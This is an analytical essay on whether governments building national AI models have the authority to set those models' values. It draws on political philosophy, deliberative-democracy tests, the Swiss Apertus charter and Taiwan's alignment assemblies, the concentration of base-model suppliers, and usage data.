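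A defender of the Emirati government might reply that the right to self-determination doesn't depend on deciding well. Margalit and Raz say that this right settles the question "who is to decide?", and that a group's decision binds even if it is wrong. This may give outsiders a reason not to force their values on the UAE, but it gives the government no authority over its own residents, because the right belongs to the group and nobody has asked the group. Margalit and Raz also make the right conditional on respect for the inhabitants' basic rights. They doubt that a group can always be trusted to decide when its interests conflict with those of its members, and mention cultures that oppress women or racial minorities.

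States have often used control over language and culture against minorities. Kayser-Bril recalls that in the mid-1930s Moscow imposed the Cyrillic alphabet on other languages of the Soviet Union because it considered foreign-looking alphabets seditious. A ministry could do something similar by accident if it trained a national model on the majority's dialect and opinions.

Democratic governments have a stronger claim to act for their people than undemocratic ones, especially if they consulted the public before choosing a model's values. But a democratic majority might still want the model to tell a young man who is attracted to men that something is wrong with him. Whether the majority is entitled to decide this depends partly on whether the country needs one answer for everyone.

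Miller discusses cases where a country has to make a single choice, such as its flag, its school curriculum, or whether to be a monarchy or a republic. Sometimes it can compromise, as South Africa did with a national anthem that switches between five languages. Miller says the majority must prevail when no compromise is possible, though he admits that the losers may no longer recognize the country as theirs.

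The usual reason for letting the majority decide is that everyone has to live with the same result, as with a national flag. This reason mostly doesn't apply to chatbots, because a country can have many of them, and each can answer different people differently or describe several views at once.

### When regions disagree

Suppose a country is deciding how its model should answer whether adult children must support their parents. Region A has 70 percent of the people, and 80 percent of them say yes. Region B has the other 30 percent, and only 20 percent of them say yes. The national share is the average of the two regions, weighted by population:

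0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The nation says yes, by 62 percent to 38, and four-fifths of region B disagree.

The builders could train the model to give the majority's answer every time. They could train it to match the national split, saying yes in 62 percent of conversations and no in the rest (distributional pluralism). Or they could train it to set out both views with the reasons for each (Overton pluralism). The table shows how often a user would hear their own view.

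| Model | Region A | Region B | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority view | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Reproduces the national split | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| Sets out both views | Always, with the opposing view | Always, with the opposing view | Always, with the opposing view |

The 43 percent is the chance that the model and a resident of B both say yes (0.62 × 0.2) plus the chance that both say no (0.38 × 0.8). A model that reproduces the split treats the regions more equally than one that gives the majority view, but its answers match fewer people's views overall. The split appears only across thousands of replies, and each user gets one reply, determined partly by chance, to a question about their own parents.

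A model can also match the national total while misrepresenting every region. If it answered yes to 50 percent of users in A and 90 percent in B, it would still answer yes 62 percent of the time nationally, but both regional figures would be badly wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a model matches the overall population perfectly while reversing the views of both groups within it. A test that compared the model only with national averages would find no error.

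Builders who try to reproduce a split in public opinion may end up with the majority view. *Aligned but Flattened* reports on six small models trained on survey answers from people in different countries. Before training, the models chose the most common human answer about 40 percent of the time. Afterwards they chose it 48 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for people. The models also used far fewer of the answer options, often just one per question, while people used an average of 3.6. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models always answered "Do not trust very much", although 54 percent of the human respondents trusted such people somewhat. The study compared countries, not regions, and larger models might do better. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that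 people often call training on average preferences "democratic", even though it smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

Setting out both views treats region B best, since nobody there hears that their view is wrong or doesn't exist. But someone has to decide which views to include. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Suppose half of region B holds a third view that nobody in A shares, giving it 15 percent support nationally. A 20 percent threshold would exclude that view if applied nationally but include it if applied within B. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where a model makes a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. They suggest the model could indicate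 how much support or certainty each answer has.

An assistant can present a range of views without being neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites evidence that models that cover more viewpoints tend to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. An assistant also sometimes has to choose. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers when asked directly about contested questions, but took sides when they had to judge between arguments, for example by favoring vegetarianism. Similarly, when a user asks for help drafting a letter that refuses money to a parent, the assistant must decide how apologetic to make it.

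Little research has tested whether models can present a range of views fairly to a group like region B. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, up to October 2026, and found none that met their criteria for testing this with a particular country or subgroup.

### Which community should decide

Region B could also have its own model. If each region's model gave that region's majority answer, the share of the country's people who heard a view they reject would fall from 38 to 20 percent. Dividing the regions into cities, and the cities into congregations, could reduce it further, until every person had an assistant that agreed with them. A government therefore can't use the number of satisfied users to decide where to stop dividing.

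The philosophers' test, whether a group matters to its members' lives, doesn't settle which group is the nation either. Hsin-Wen Lee's *Cultural Nationalism as Ideal Theory* (2014) defines a national community by its shared culture, not its political status, so one state can contain several nations. Margalit and Raz accept that people often belong to several encompassing groups at once, including religions and social classes. Language is no better a guide. Kayser-Bril quotes the 18th-century philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder, who thought every nation had its own language, but points out that many states, including Montenegro, were founded first and codified their languages later.

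Catalonia launched a regional language model in 2023, according to CNAS. The region has its own language and parliament, and Catalans are a minority in Spain. If Spain may build a model because Spaniards can't vote in California, Catalans can argue that they may build one too because they are always outvoted in Madrid. Some residents of Catalonia could make the same argument against a model with "Catalan values", since more of them habitually speak Spanish than Catalan.

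Tamil Nadu, in southern India, is one of five regions that together began six such projects in the first half of 2026, as many as all the world's regions had begun in the previous three years. India resembles the worked example, because opposition to inter-caste marriage is much weaker in the South than in the country as a whole. A model that gave a father in Chennai the national majority's view would be giving him a view that only about a third of southerners strongly hold. But a Dalit in Tamil Nadu may not want the state to have the final say, because the national constitution also protects her from local majorities. Letting regions set a model's values therefore suits regional minorities, but may leave minorities within a region less safe than national control would.

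Arabic raises the opposite problem because more than twenty states share it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with survey answers from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco and treats each country as a separate population. A model can't make that distinction from a user's language alone. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. A model would therefore treat the same position as neutral for an Egyptian and a Moroccan who both write in standard Arabic without naming their country.

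The builders of Jais 2 wanted it to follow "regional communication norms", but no government represents the whole region. The UAE has about a million citizens, while Egypt has more than a hundred million people. Egyptians have no more say in Abu Dhabi's model than in OpenAI's, so the complaint about foreign companies setting an AI's values applies equally when Egyptians use Jais 2.

Some communities make this claim against their own state. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) traces one idea of data sovereignty to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted against the federal government their rights to own and control their data. If Canada trained a national model on these nations' stories without their permission, it would be acting toward them as an outside power.

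A country doesn't have to choose a single group to set the values of the AI its people use. Margalit and Raz tie self-determination to a territory and grant it only to a group that forms a substantial majority there, because the political world consists of territorial states. Two governments can't both have the final say over Barcelona, but a woman who lives there can write to her daughter's school with a Catalan model, do her taxes with a Spanish one and ask Claude about her marriage.

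### Offering a model and imposing one

In a 2018 interview with spiked, *The strangers in our midst*, Miller defends national self-determination but says it is "not quite the same as national sovereignty", because sovereignty suggests exclusive control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* leaves open whether self-determination requires a state with complete authority or something less. For AI, something less seems to be enough, because a people that can build and keep its own assistant doesn't have to depend on foreign companies, even if many of its members prefer foreign assistants.

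A government that funds an optional model also needs only weaker versions of the four premises to justify it. It can be wrong about what its people value without forcing the mistake on anyone. People who dislike the model's answers about caste can use another model, and the public can keep debating caste. Even an autocracy does less harm with a model that its people can ignore. The government must still justify the spending, because taxpayers pay for the model whether they like it or not. Public broadcasters raise the same problem, and most democracies accept them if they are independent enough of the government.

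A state that imposes a model must show that its people shouldn't have the alternatives. The evidence on persuasion makes this difficult. If assistants have little effect on people's values, people need little protection from them. If the effect is large, a government that controls the only permitted assistant gains enormous power over what its people think, including what they think of the government.

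The best argument for compulsion is that individually reasonable choices can add up to a result many people regret. Each Catalan may sensibly choose the assistant that works best, which is probably American and better in English or Spanish than in Catalan. If everyone does this, people will write less Catalan, and many of them will regret it. Governments defend language laws and film quotas in this way. But the argument first supports milder measures, such as paying for a better Catalan model or requiring foreign assistants to work well in Catalan. It is also much stronger for languages than for moral judgements, because people need others to speak a language with, but they can go on disapproving of divorce whatever their neighbors' chatbots say.

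A state may still bind every assistant by ordinary laws, such as those against defamation, without relying on a theory of national culture. It can also choose which models its own officials use, so Russia's plan to reserve some state systems for approved models is easier to defend than a similar rule for the public would be. But a model that nobody is required to use can become hard to avoid. If officials in Maharashtra draft their replies with Sarvam's assistant, a citizen who writes to them can't opt out of it. The more a state builds its model into schools and public offices, the more it owes people the justification it would owe them if no other model were allowed.

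Yew and colleagues report that GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position, and that this spurred efforts to build Korean models. The government may reasonably fund a model that explains why it considers the islets Korean. But if it stopped every other assistant from mentioning Japan's claim, it would hide a fact that Koreans need to know to respond to that claim.

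## Whether any public deliberation lies behind these models

A government would have a better claim to set a national model's values if it had asked its people how the model should behave, rather than only paying for it. Switzerland and Taiwan have come closest to asking. Swiss researchers surveyed residents about principles the researchers had already written, while Taiwanese citizens helped write some of the principles at public workshops. The American companies whose chatbots these programs are supposed to replace have also experimented with public input, so a national program has to consult the public better than they did to improve on them.

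### Five tests

Public deliberation is open, inclusive and informed reasoning by citizens or their representatives that affects a decision. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen adds that participants must treat each other as equals and should be able to see that the outcome came from their deliberation. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, turned such ideals into a procedure called the deliberative poll. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced reading material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey records what people think after studying the subject, which may differ from what they would say in an ordinary poll.

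These ideas suggest five questions to ask about any national model:

1. Did anyone put the value questions to the public?
2. Did the people affected take part, or at least a fair sample of them?
3. Did participants exchange reasons and receive balanced information?
4. Did the result change the model's training or rules?
5. Can the public reopen the decision?

The last question matters because Habermas sees a majority decision as a pause in an argument that the minority may still win.

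No real process could fully meet Habermas's standard, so the tests are matters of degree. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) applies his standard to national models, with Denmark as its example, and uses a scale that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969. The bottom of the scale is for events staged to legitimate a decision already made. In the middle, officials consult citizens but don't have to act on what they hear, and at the top, citizens have real control. Beltoft and colleagues don't insist on citizen control, but they want organizers to state where their process falls on the scale.

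### Switzerland's charter

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Apertus project with Switzerland's national supercomputing center. The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter for the first version of the model, released in September 2025. The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses, on subjects such as preventing harm, resolving value conflicts and keeping humans in control. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, writes in the slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the charter "reflects our current view on how AI models ought to behave".

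The team then recruited 163 Swiss residents through an online survey company and a university laboratory, and kept the answers of the roughly 88 percent who passed an attention check. Each respondent read all 11 articles and rated how far a chatbot should follow them. *Apertus* reports that, excluding neutral answers, agreement ranged from 92.6 percent, for the article on not giving licensed professional advice, to 99.4 percent.

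The figures are this high partly because of the questions, since few people will say that a chatbot shouldn't be accurate, courteous or careful. In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance and placed the one on resolving value conflicts relatively low, although it matters most when two good principles point to different answers. Respondents weren't offered a rival charter and didn't discuss their answers with one another. The survey is decent evidence that the charter doesn't offend the Swiss public, but the exercise belongs in the middle of Arnstein's scale at best.

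The charter did affect training, which many consultations fail to do. The team included 226 questions and answers based on it among about 4.2 million training examples. Most of the charter's influence came later, through Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B. The team had Qwen pick out prompts whose answers depend on a person's ideology, and added prompts from other collections for a total of 72,698. The team then gave Qwen the whole charter and told it to score possible replies to these prompts from 1 to 9, without thinking or explaining. Finally, the team trained Apertus towards the replies that scored well.

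Qwen therefore made many of the judgements that the charter left open. If a user asks whether adult children must support their parents, a reply could stress the charter's call to respect personal autonomy or the respect for cultural diversity found in the constitutional values behind it. Whichever reply Qwen scored higher would shape the model. Even deciding which questions are controversial proved hard. When volunteers from the two universities labelled a sample of prompts, they all agreed on only 52 percent of them, and the classifier matched the human labels 73 percent of the time.

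In 2025 the team promised to open the charter to "a democratized process" involving other institutions and communities. The release of Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 renamed the document the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The paper *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the charter introduced with the first version. The paper also describes help from 15 outside organizations, whose roughly 50 engineers and experts tested whether the new models were ready to deploy, which is useful work but not a public discussion of values.

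Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. This gives a dissenting company or university a real option but does little for an ordinary citizen. *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, SATW's interview with the AI ethicist Ning Wang, says of Apertus that transparency can expose political questions, such as which assumptions go into alignment, but "cannot settle them".

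Switzerland could easily hold a proper deliberation about the charter. In November 2025, two months after the first release, the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva brought together 40 citizens for four days to discuss AI. In their survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, 57 percent trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, and 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities to do so. People may therefore be content to let academics write the charter, but they could judge that better after discussing it. An assembly on a national charter would also need German, Italian and Romansh speakers.

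### Taiwan's assemblies

In Taiwan, citizens took part at the drafting stage. The Ministry of Digital Affairs joined an international project in May 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on AI. The ministry wanted everyone to be able to help decide the direction of AI, according to its *Alignment Assemblies*. An official says in a transcript on archive.tw that the ministry held deliberative workshops that August and September.

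Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, said in another transcript on archive.tw that the process combined facilitated conversations in Taipei and Tainan with an online stage on Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Tang said that this "co-created a constitutional document". In remarks published by moda, Tang linked two all-day workshops to TAIDE, the national model, and spoke of "our collective constitution".

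By Tang's account, Taiwan did well on publicity and on the exchange of reasons. It is unclear whether the document had any effect on TAIDE, which the citizens who gave up a whole day would presumably want to know. The engineers could have written example answers from it, had another model score replies against it as the Swiss team did, or not used it at all.

The ministry held its larger assembly on 23 March 2024, using Fishkin's method on an online platform from Stanford. moda's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* reports that the organizers sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen numbers, received 1,760 valid responses, and selected participants to match the population by gender, age and place of residence. The 447 people who attended met in 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who work with digital technology. Seven experts had advised on the event and the reading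 material.

Fewer than 1% of the messages produced a usable response. The people who replied were probably more interested in AI than their neighbors, and matching them by age and gender doesn't correct for that. Even so, this was a much more serious attempt at inclusion and informed discussion than a short questionnaire.

The four questions concerned large platforms, not the values of a national model. One was whether to rely on companies' self-regulation or on stronger government supervision. The others were about how platforms should use AI to analyze threats to reliable information, help users deal with them, and raise standards. Some of the answers would still be relevant to TAIDE. Participants wanted the platforms' chatbots to draw mainly on peer-reviewed science and mainstream news, which is a judgement about whom to trust. They also asked how a government could evaluate AI neutrally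 without suppressing free speech, a question that matters more for a model the government pays for.

The ministry, moda, promised that the participants' views would be "important references" for AI policy. On 17 April it discussed them with international technology companies, which responded favorably to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation center. The ministry also linked the results to a draft law that would require online advertisements to disclose deepfakes. The government had already proposed that draft, so the link doesn't show that the assembly influenced it.

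Tang has since said, in a transcript on archive.tw, that the ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk and invites the people those AI systems harm. If so, Taiwan already has a procedure it could use to ask what TAIDE should tell people about marriage, religion or relations with China.

### Consultation in Russia, India, France and the UAE

Russia passed a different AI bill from the one it put out for public comment. The draft published in March 2026 covered individuals' rights, the duties of companies that supply and use AI, and intellectual property. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that lawyers, businesses and even organizations linked to the government attacked it as badly written. Several interest groups seemed to have drafted separate parts of it, and it gave officials many new powers without solving the industry's legal problems. By June, a narrower bill on large models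 had replaced it.

The criticism probably helped to stop the first draft, so the consultation had some effect. But the public had commented on a text that never became law, and parliament rushed through its replacement. The ministry has since opened its draft testing rules for discussion. Russians can object to how the state will test models for traditional values, but their comments can't change the list of values, which comes from a presidential decree.

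India and France have invited the public to comment on AI regulation and broad policy priorities. In January 2025, India's IT ministry asked for comments on a report about AI governance, and in France an online consultation drew thousands of people before the Paris AI summit that February. People could have taken part in either without learning how Sarvam or Mistral trains its models to answer questions about caste or headscarves.

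India's government asked developers to submit proposals for the models themselves. Sarvam has not published its specification, so Indians can't debate it. A French ministry can buy Mistral's models without asking anyone outside the ministry how the models should answer.

People in the UAE can debate the open training materials for K2 Think V2, but they have no vote they could use to press for changes. The public description of Jais 2's norms is too general for people to identify specific norms to debate.

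### What the companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants proposed statements on Polis and voted on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small experimental model to follow it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic's customers continued to use models trained on the company's constitution, but Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

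Polis lets participants vote against a statement but not reply to it. The method also favored agreement, so proposals on questions that divided participants, such as whether the common good should come before individual liberty, didn't make it into the constitution. A chatbot's developers most need guidance on those questions, because almost any reasonable developer would have reached the same answer on the others.

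OpenAI worked with the same nonprofit in June 2023. In Tang's account, 1,000 American participants ranked competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness, and helped set the agenda for an online forum. Later the company ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, says their views "directly informed some modifications" to the rules but describes the studies as "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". It doesn't specify the modifications. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people, this time from many countries, and again adopted some of the changes they favored.

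| Exercise | Value questions put to the public | People included | Reasons exchanged | Effect on a model | Who can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus charter | Yes, after the team had written it | 163 Swiss residents | No, survey only | Charter used in training the released models | The team, which promised a wider process |
| Taiwan's 2023 workshops | Yes | Participants online and in two cities | Yes, face to face | Unclear | Unclear |
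| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | Yes, about large platforms | 447 people, from random invitations | Yes, with reading material | None reported for TAIDE | The ministry, through further assemblies |
| Russia's 2026 consultations | On a discarded bill and the testing rules | Anyone who chose to comment | Written comments | Values already fixed by decree | The government |
| Anthropic's 2023 experiment | Yes | About 1,000 Americans | Votes on statements, without replies | An experimental model, and later one principle in Claude 3 | The company |
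| OpenAI's pilots | Yes, to those taking part | About 1,000 people | Comments on behavior and rules | Some changes to the Model Spec | The company |

Switzerland and Taiwan each improve on the companies in one way. The Swiss team used its charter to train the model it released, and published how it did so. Taiwan let people argue with one another in person. But Anthropic let participants propose principles, which the Swiss respondents couldn't do. Its experiment also had a documented effect on a model, which Taiwan's workshops so far lack. India, France and the UAE can't yet claim to have done better than the companies on deliberation.

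National programs have an advantage in choosing whom to ask. A thousand Americans can't speak for a user in Kenya, and OpenAI would struggle to say who could. The Swiss team at least knew which public it wanted to represent, although people anywhere can download its model.

### Whether a budget vote is enough

Defenders of these programs can reply that elected parliaments already deliberate on the public's behalf, and that a citizens' assembly of forty volunteers has no obvious right to overrule several hundred elected members. Members of parliament represent everyone, debate in public and can be voted out. Most countries fund schools, museums and broadcasters through parliament, without holding a citizens' assembly on each textbook.

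This is a good argument for a parliament's authority to fund a model, but it doesn't show that the parliament chose the model's values. Members can approve only what they could have known about and rejected. When India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, neither the government nor parliament had Sarvam's specification to consider. A member who opposed the budget could have objected to the cost or to funding AI instead of hospitals, but could not have amended the model's answer about inter-caste marriage, because there was no such answer to review. Similarly, the Swiss parliament's funding of ETH Zurich and EPFL does not mean that its members endorsed the 11 articles.

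Budgets also often get little debate. India's lower house usually votes on most ministries' spending without discussing it, a practice known as the guillotine. In France, much of the state's support for Mistral consists of contracts and a small shareholding, which parliament considers only as parts of much larger budgets. The argument is weakest in the UAE, where the Federal National Council is advisory and the emirates' rulers appoint half its members.

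A democracy that funds a broadcaster usually gives it a published charter, sets up a board to enforce that charter, and keeps ministers away from individual programs. A similar arrangement could work for a national model, with parliament debating the principles and an independent body applying them. This would protect the model from a government that wanted it to repeat the official position, a real danger if parliament's majority wrote the answers itself.

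### What engineers can properly decide

A parliament can't write millions of example answers, so it has to delegate. Democracies already have rules that limit delegation. American courts allow Congress to give an agency discretion if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. German constitutional law requires parliament to decide for itself the matters most essential to basic rights. By either standard, India's condition that models follow "ethical AI principles" leaves too much open. An engineer can't use it to decide what to tell the father who wants to stop his daughter's wedding. A one-sentence instruction to follow the constitution's commitment to equality when public opinion conflicts with it would give the engineer a usable answer.

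Even with clear principles, some technical choices are also choices about values. For version 1.5, the Apertus team (Xu and colleagues) wanted another round of training on the charter, in which a judge model reads each reply and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely, and the model learns from that advice. The team tried two judges, the Apertus model itself and a newer Qwen model. Apertus followed the charter more closely when it judged its own replies, with a win rate of 73.2 percent compared with 67.4 percent when Qwen was the judge, but its mathematics performance fell by roughly 3 percent, and the team chose Qwen.

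They also released the larger of their two models without this round of training because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics, a problem they later traced to an inconsistent setting in the software that splits text into tokens. The omission probably mattered little, since earlier training had already raised the larger model's charter score by 21.3 points, and the corrected round added only 2.4 percent. Both decisions were reasonable for a team building a general-purpose model, but in each case engineers decided how much adherence to the charter was worth giving up for better mathematics, without guidance from any outside body on how to weigh the two.

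Officials can properly delegate such decisions if someone answerable to the public has set the principles, and if the engineers report the trade-offs they made and can be overruled. The Apertus team meets the reporting condition unusually well. Its use of Qwen to score replies is harder to defend as delegation, because a Swiss official can ask an engineer to justify a decision, but Qwen's explanation of why it gave a reply 6 out of 9 may have little to do with how it arrived at the score.

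### Keeping disagreement on the record

Beltoft and colleagues propose a way to record disagreements that remain after public deliberation. Their constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Commitments based on human rights would count as settled from the start. A provision would be contested if the disagreement survived informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and divided identifiable groups rather than scattered individuals. The constitution would then include both the main version and the minority's version, written by the same body so that the minority's version wasn't drafted less well. Underdetermined provisions would leave a matter open until the model was used in a particular setting, for example because two countries' laws conflicted.

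In India, equality between castes would probably be settled under this scheme, since the constitution already promises it. The duty of adult children to support their parents could be contested if regions or religious communities still disagreed after hearing each other's reasons. A model could then set out both views, or use the main version by default and let some deployments adopt the other. Anyone reading the record could also see if the same community lost every time, which would be a sign that another group had captured the process.

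Someone still has to choose the first participants and decide what counts as settled before any process exists that could authorize those choices. Beltoft and colleagues admit this and ask the designers to be open about who they are and who appointed them.

The scheme was also tested in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whose members were model developers. Some citizens tried to insert harmful provisions. The process withstood these attempts in at least 95 percent of runs until more than 55 percent of citizens were saboteurs. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, it withstood them almost regardless of what the citizens did, but the citizens had little power.

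The result depends on the assumption that all the developers are honest, which a skeptical public would want to check. The simulation also gives every provision a hidden label, harmful or harmless, that honest members usually recognize. A dispute about supporting parents has no such label, so the simulation measures resistance to sabotage and can't show whether the process is fair to honest people who disagree.

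Its most practical finding is that, even with no saboteurs, the committee finished the average run with 465 items waiting because it could handle only 20 per round. A real assembly would have the same difficulty, and whoever decided which questions it heard first would have considerable influence over the model.

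## Whether value-setting power spreads or AI fragments

Hardly any national program has let the public deliberate on its model's values. Defenders of these programs can concede this and still argue that many governments choosing values is better than a few American and Chinese companies choosing them for everyone. That argument works only if the programs take value-setting power away from those companies.

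Value-setting power spreads only if three conditions hold. More organizations must be able to decide how a model answers, without inheriting the answers from today's leading companies or needing their permission. People must use the new models, and the models must be good enough to replace the foreign ones. Someone who mainly wants help with homework or coding will pick the assistant that does this best, and will probably also ask it personal questions, such as how to handle problems in a marriage.

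If value-setting power spreads, different models will answer the same question differently, which is often harmless. If a Korean model says that adult children must support their parents and a Swedish model calls it a personal choice, nobody has to reconcile the two answers. Fragmentation is the narrower problem of countries making separate value choices with no procedure for settling matters that cross borders. If a Korean model and a Japanese model each present their own government's claim to Dokdo as fact, people in both countries will find it harder to understand what the other side wants. Countries have handled such conflicts before. French and German historians, for example, wrote a joint school textbook, whose first volume came out in 2006, but no similar arrangement exists for chatbots.

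A model's refusal rules affect people in other countries more readily than its opinions do. If one country releases an open-weight model that will help design a weapon, people everywhere can download it. Chavez (2026) reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that 37 of the 50 government-backed language-model projects in the CNAS index had released their weights by January 2026, some with restrictions. Another six had promised to, and only three were clearly closed. In each project, the government or its developers decided what the model would refuse, and that decision also affects people in other countries.

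### Who supplies the base models

Forty of the 50 projects disclosed how they built their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and four did both. Several of the 23 projects that relied on someone else's base model used more than one, for a total of 36 uses.

| Base model | Supplier | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, US | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
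| Gemma | Google, US | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI, US | 3 |
| Not listed | Unknown | 1 |

That makes six suppliers, but the number is misleading because Meta supplies far more than the others. A standard correction is to square each supplier's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of suppliers = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. If four suppliers have a quarter each, the squares add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so the effective number is 4. If one of the four has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, the effective number is only about 1.06. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to judge how concentrated a market is.

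For the 36 uses, the calculation is:

(14² + 7² + 6² + 5² + 3² + 1²) / 36² = 316 / 1,296 ≈ 0.244

1 / 0.244 ≈ 4.1

The supply is therefore about as concentrated as if four companies shared it equally. By country, there are 23 American uses, 7 French, 5 Chinese and the unlisted one. If that one comes from a fourth country, the squares of these counts add up to 604, and the effective number of countries is 1,296 / 604, or about 2.1. Whisper arguably doesn't belong in the count, since it only transcribes speech and doesn't give advice. Without it, the effective numbers are 3.5 suppliers and 2.3 countries.

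These figures measure how evenly the supply is divided, but they can't show whether it has moved beyond the two leading countries. If five of the Llama uses had been Qwen instead, the effective number of countries would have risen from 2.1 to 2.7, although power would only have moved from the United States to China. The two countries' combined share is more informative. American and Chinese companies supplied 28 of the 36 uses, or 78 percent, and Mistral supplied seven of the other eight.

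The calculation also leaves out the 17 projects that trained from scratch. If each counts as its own supplier, used once, the effective number of suppliers doubles to 8.4. The effective number of countries rises to at most 4.5, and only if all 17 projects are in different countries. Most of the independence at this stage of training therefore comes from projects that trained from scratch.

Both 4.1 and 8.4 are indirect measures of who sets values. The lower figure understates the independence of teams that share a base model, because they write their own example answers and fine-tuning can reverse a particular judgement. The higher figure overstates the independence of teams that train from scratch, since some of them use text generated by other companies' models. Both figures also weight all models equally, regardless of how many people use them.

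#### Changes since January 2026

In CNAS's mid-2026 data, 14 of the 25 projects that disclosed a base model were built on Llama, the same number as in January, when 23 projects had disclosed one. Three-fifths of the foreign bases were American. Before 2025, only Singapore's SEA-LION had used a Chinese model, but by mid-2026 projects in six countries had done so. One was Kazakhstan, whose national model reportedly uses a proprietary base from 01.AI. The number of projects that train a model from scratch has also grown rapidly, which CNAS attributes to governments' fear of losing access to foreign providers.

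That fear seems reasonable, because the supply of open models may be shrinking. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has said that the company's Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, its own tests put the model's chemical and biological capabilities in the company's "high risk" category. Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach to Qwen, according to Chavez. Taiwan's TAIDE and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started from Llama. Their builders can keep the versions they have but may have no successor to move to.

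If the leading open models disappear, power could become either more or less concentrated. Some governments would turn to Gemma and rely on an American supplier. Others would train from scratch, and any who released their weights would give other countries a new base to build on. Mistral might gain too, though its recent record is weak. After Poland announced a model based on Mistral's in February 2025, no other project in the index announced one that year, even though European politicians talked constantly about AI sovereignty. New European projects such as Apertus and Spain's ALIA trained from scratch instead.

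### Who uses the national assistants

Where people can choose freely, most choose American assistants. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* covers 37 countries, including India, France, South Korea and Switzerland, from February 2024 to March 2026. It found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for essentially all web traffic to chatbots. The method leaves out phone apps. It also does not show how many people use both a national assistant and ChatGPT, because it counts each visitor once and assumes that users of smaller chatbots also visit one of the big three.

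Figures for single countries show the national assistants more clearly.

| Country | Date | ChatGPT | Domestic assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | September 2025 | 21.6 million monthly visitors | Mistral's Le Chat: 1.5 million |
| South Korea | April 2026 | 23.45 million monthly app users | SK Telecom's A.: 1.25 million; Wrtn: 0.93 million |
| India | February 2026 | More than 100 million weekly users | Sarvam's Indus: no comparable figure |
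| Russia | January 2026 | No meaningful use | Yandex Browser, which includes the assistant Alice: 71 million monthly users |

The French figures come from Médiamétrie's *Young People at the Forefront of the Conversational AI Revolution*. About 24.5 million people in France used a chatbot that month, so Le Chat reached roughly 6 percent of them, seven months after President Macron urged the country to download it. Google's Gemini had nearly twice as many visitors as Le Chat. Mistral's position doesn't seem to have improved much since. In SE Ranking's *The European Parliament replaced Google with Qwant for search*, Mistral accounts for 0.85 percent of the visits that AI tools send to websites in France, down slightly from the year before, and 0.24 percent across the EU. SE Ranking sells marketing software, and its measure counts only conversations in which someone clicks a link. Worldwide,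 ChatGPT had 80.48 percent of such visits in September 2026, according to Statcounter figures that Belfiore (2026) reports in *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre*.

South Korea's domestic AI apps have lost users while the market has grown. In December 2024, SK Telecom's assistant, A., had 2.45 million users and the startup Wrtn had 2.32 million, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI App Usage Time Increased 8 Times in One Year*. Over the next 16 months, A. lost about half its users and Wrtn lost 60 percent, while ChatGPT's user count more than tripled, according to figures from the same tracking firm in Jo (2026), *"One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance*. Meanwhile, the government was paying companies, including SK Telecom, to build better Korean models.

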